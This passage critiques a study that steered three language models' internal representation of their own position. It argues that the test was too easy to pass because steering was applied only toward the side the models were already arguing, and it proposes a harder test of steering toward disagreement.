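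The same steering had almost no effect on any of the three models when they were asked to argue a side. The paper concludes that models compute their position in every context but use it only in some. This is plausible, but the test was too easy to pass. The researchers steered only the requests to argue against the model's position, and they steered towards agreement with the requested side. The models were already arguing that side about as strongly as the scale could record, so the steering could add little.

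The one visible change was in the opposite direction, with Qwen's own influence in advocacy rising from 0.03 to 0.50. Since the researchers steered only one of the two replies in each pair, that reply must have become almost a full point weaker. A harder test would steer the model towards disagreement while it argues for a side it rejects. If the argument stayed just as strong, that would be much better evidence that the model sets its own position aside when asked to argue for another.
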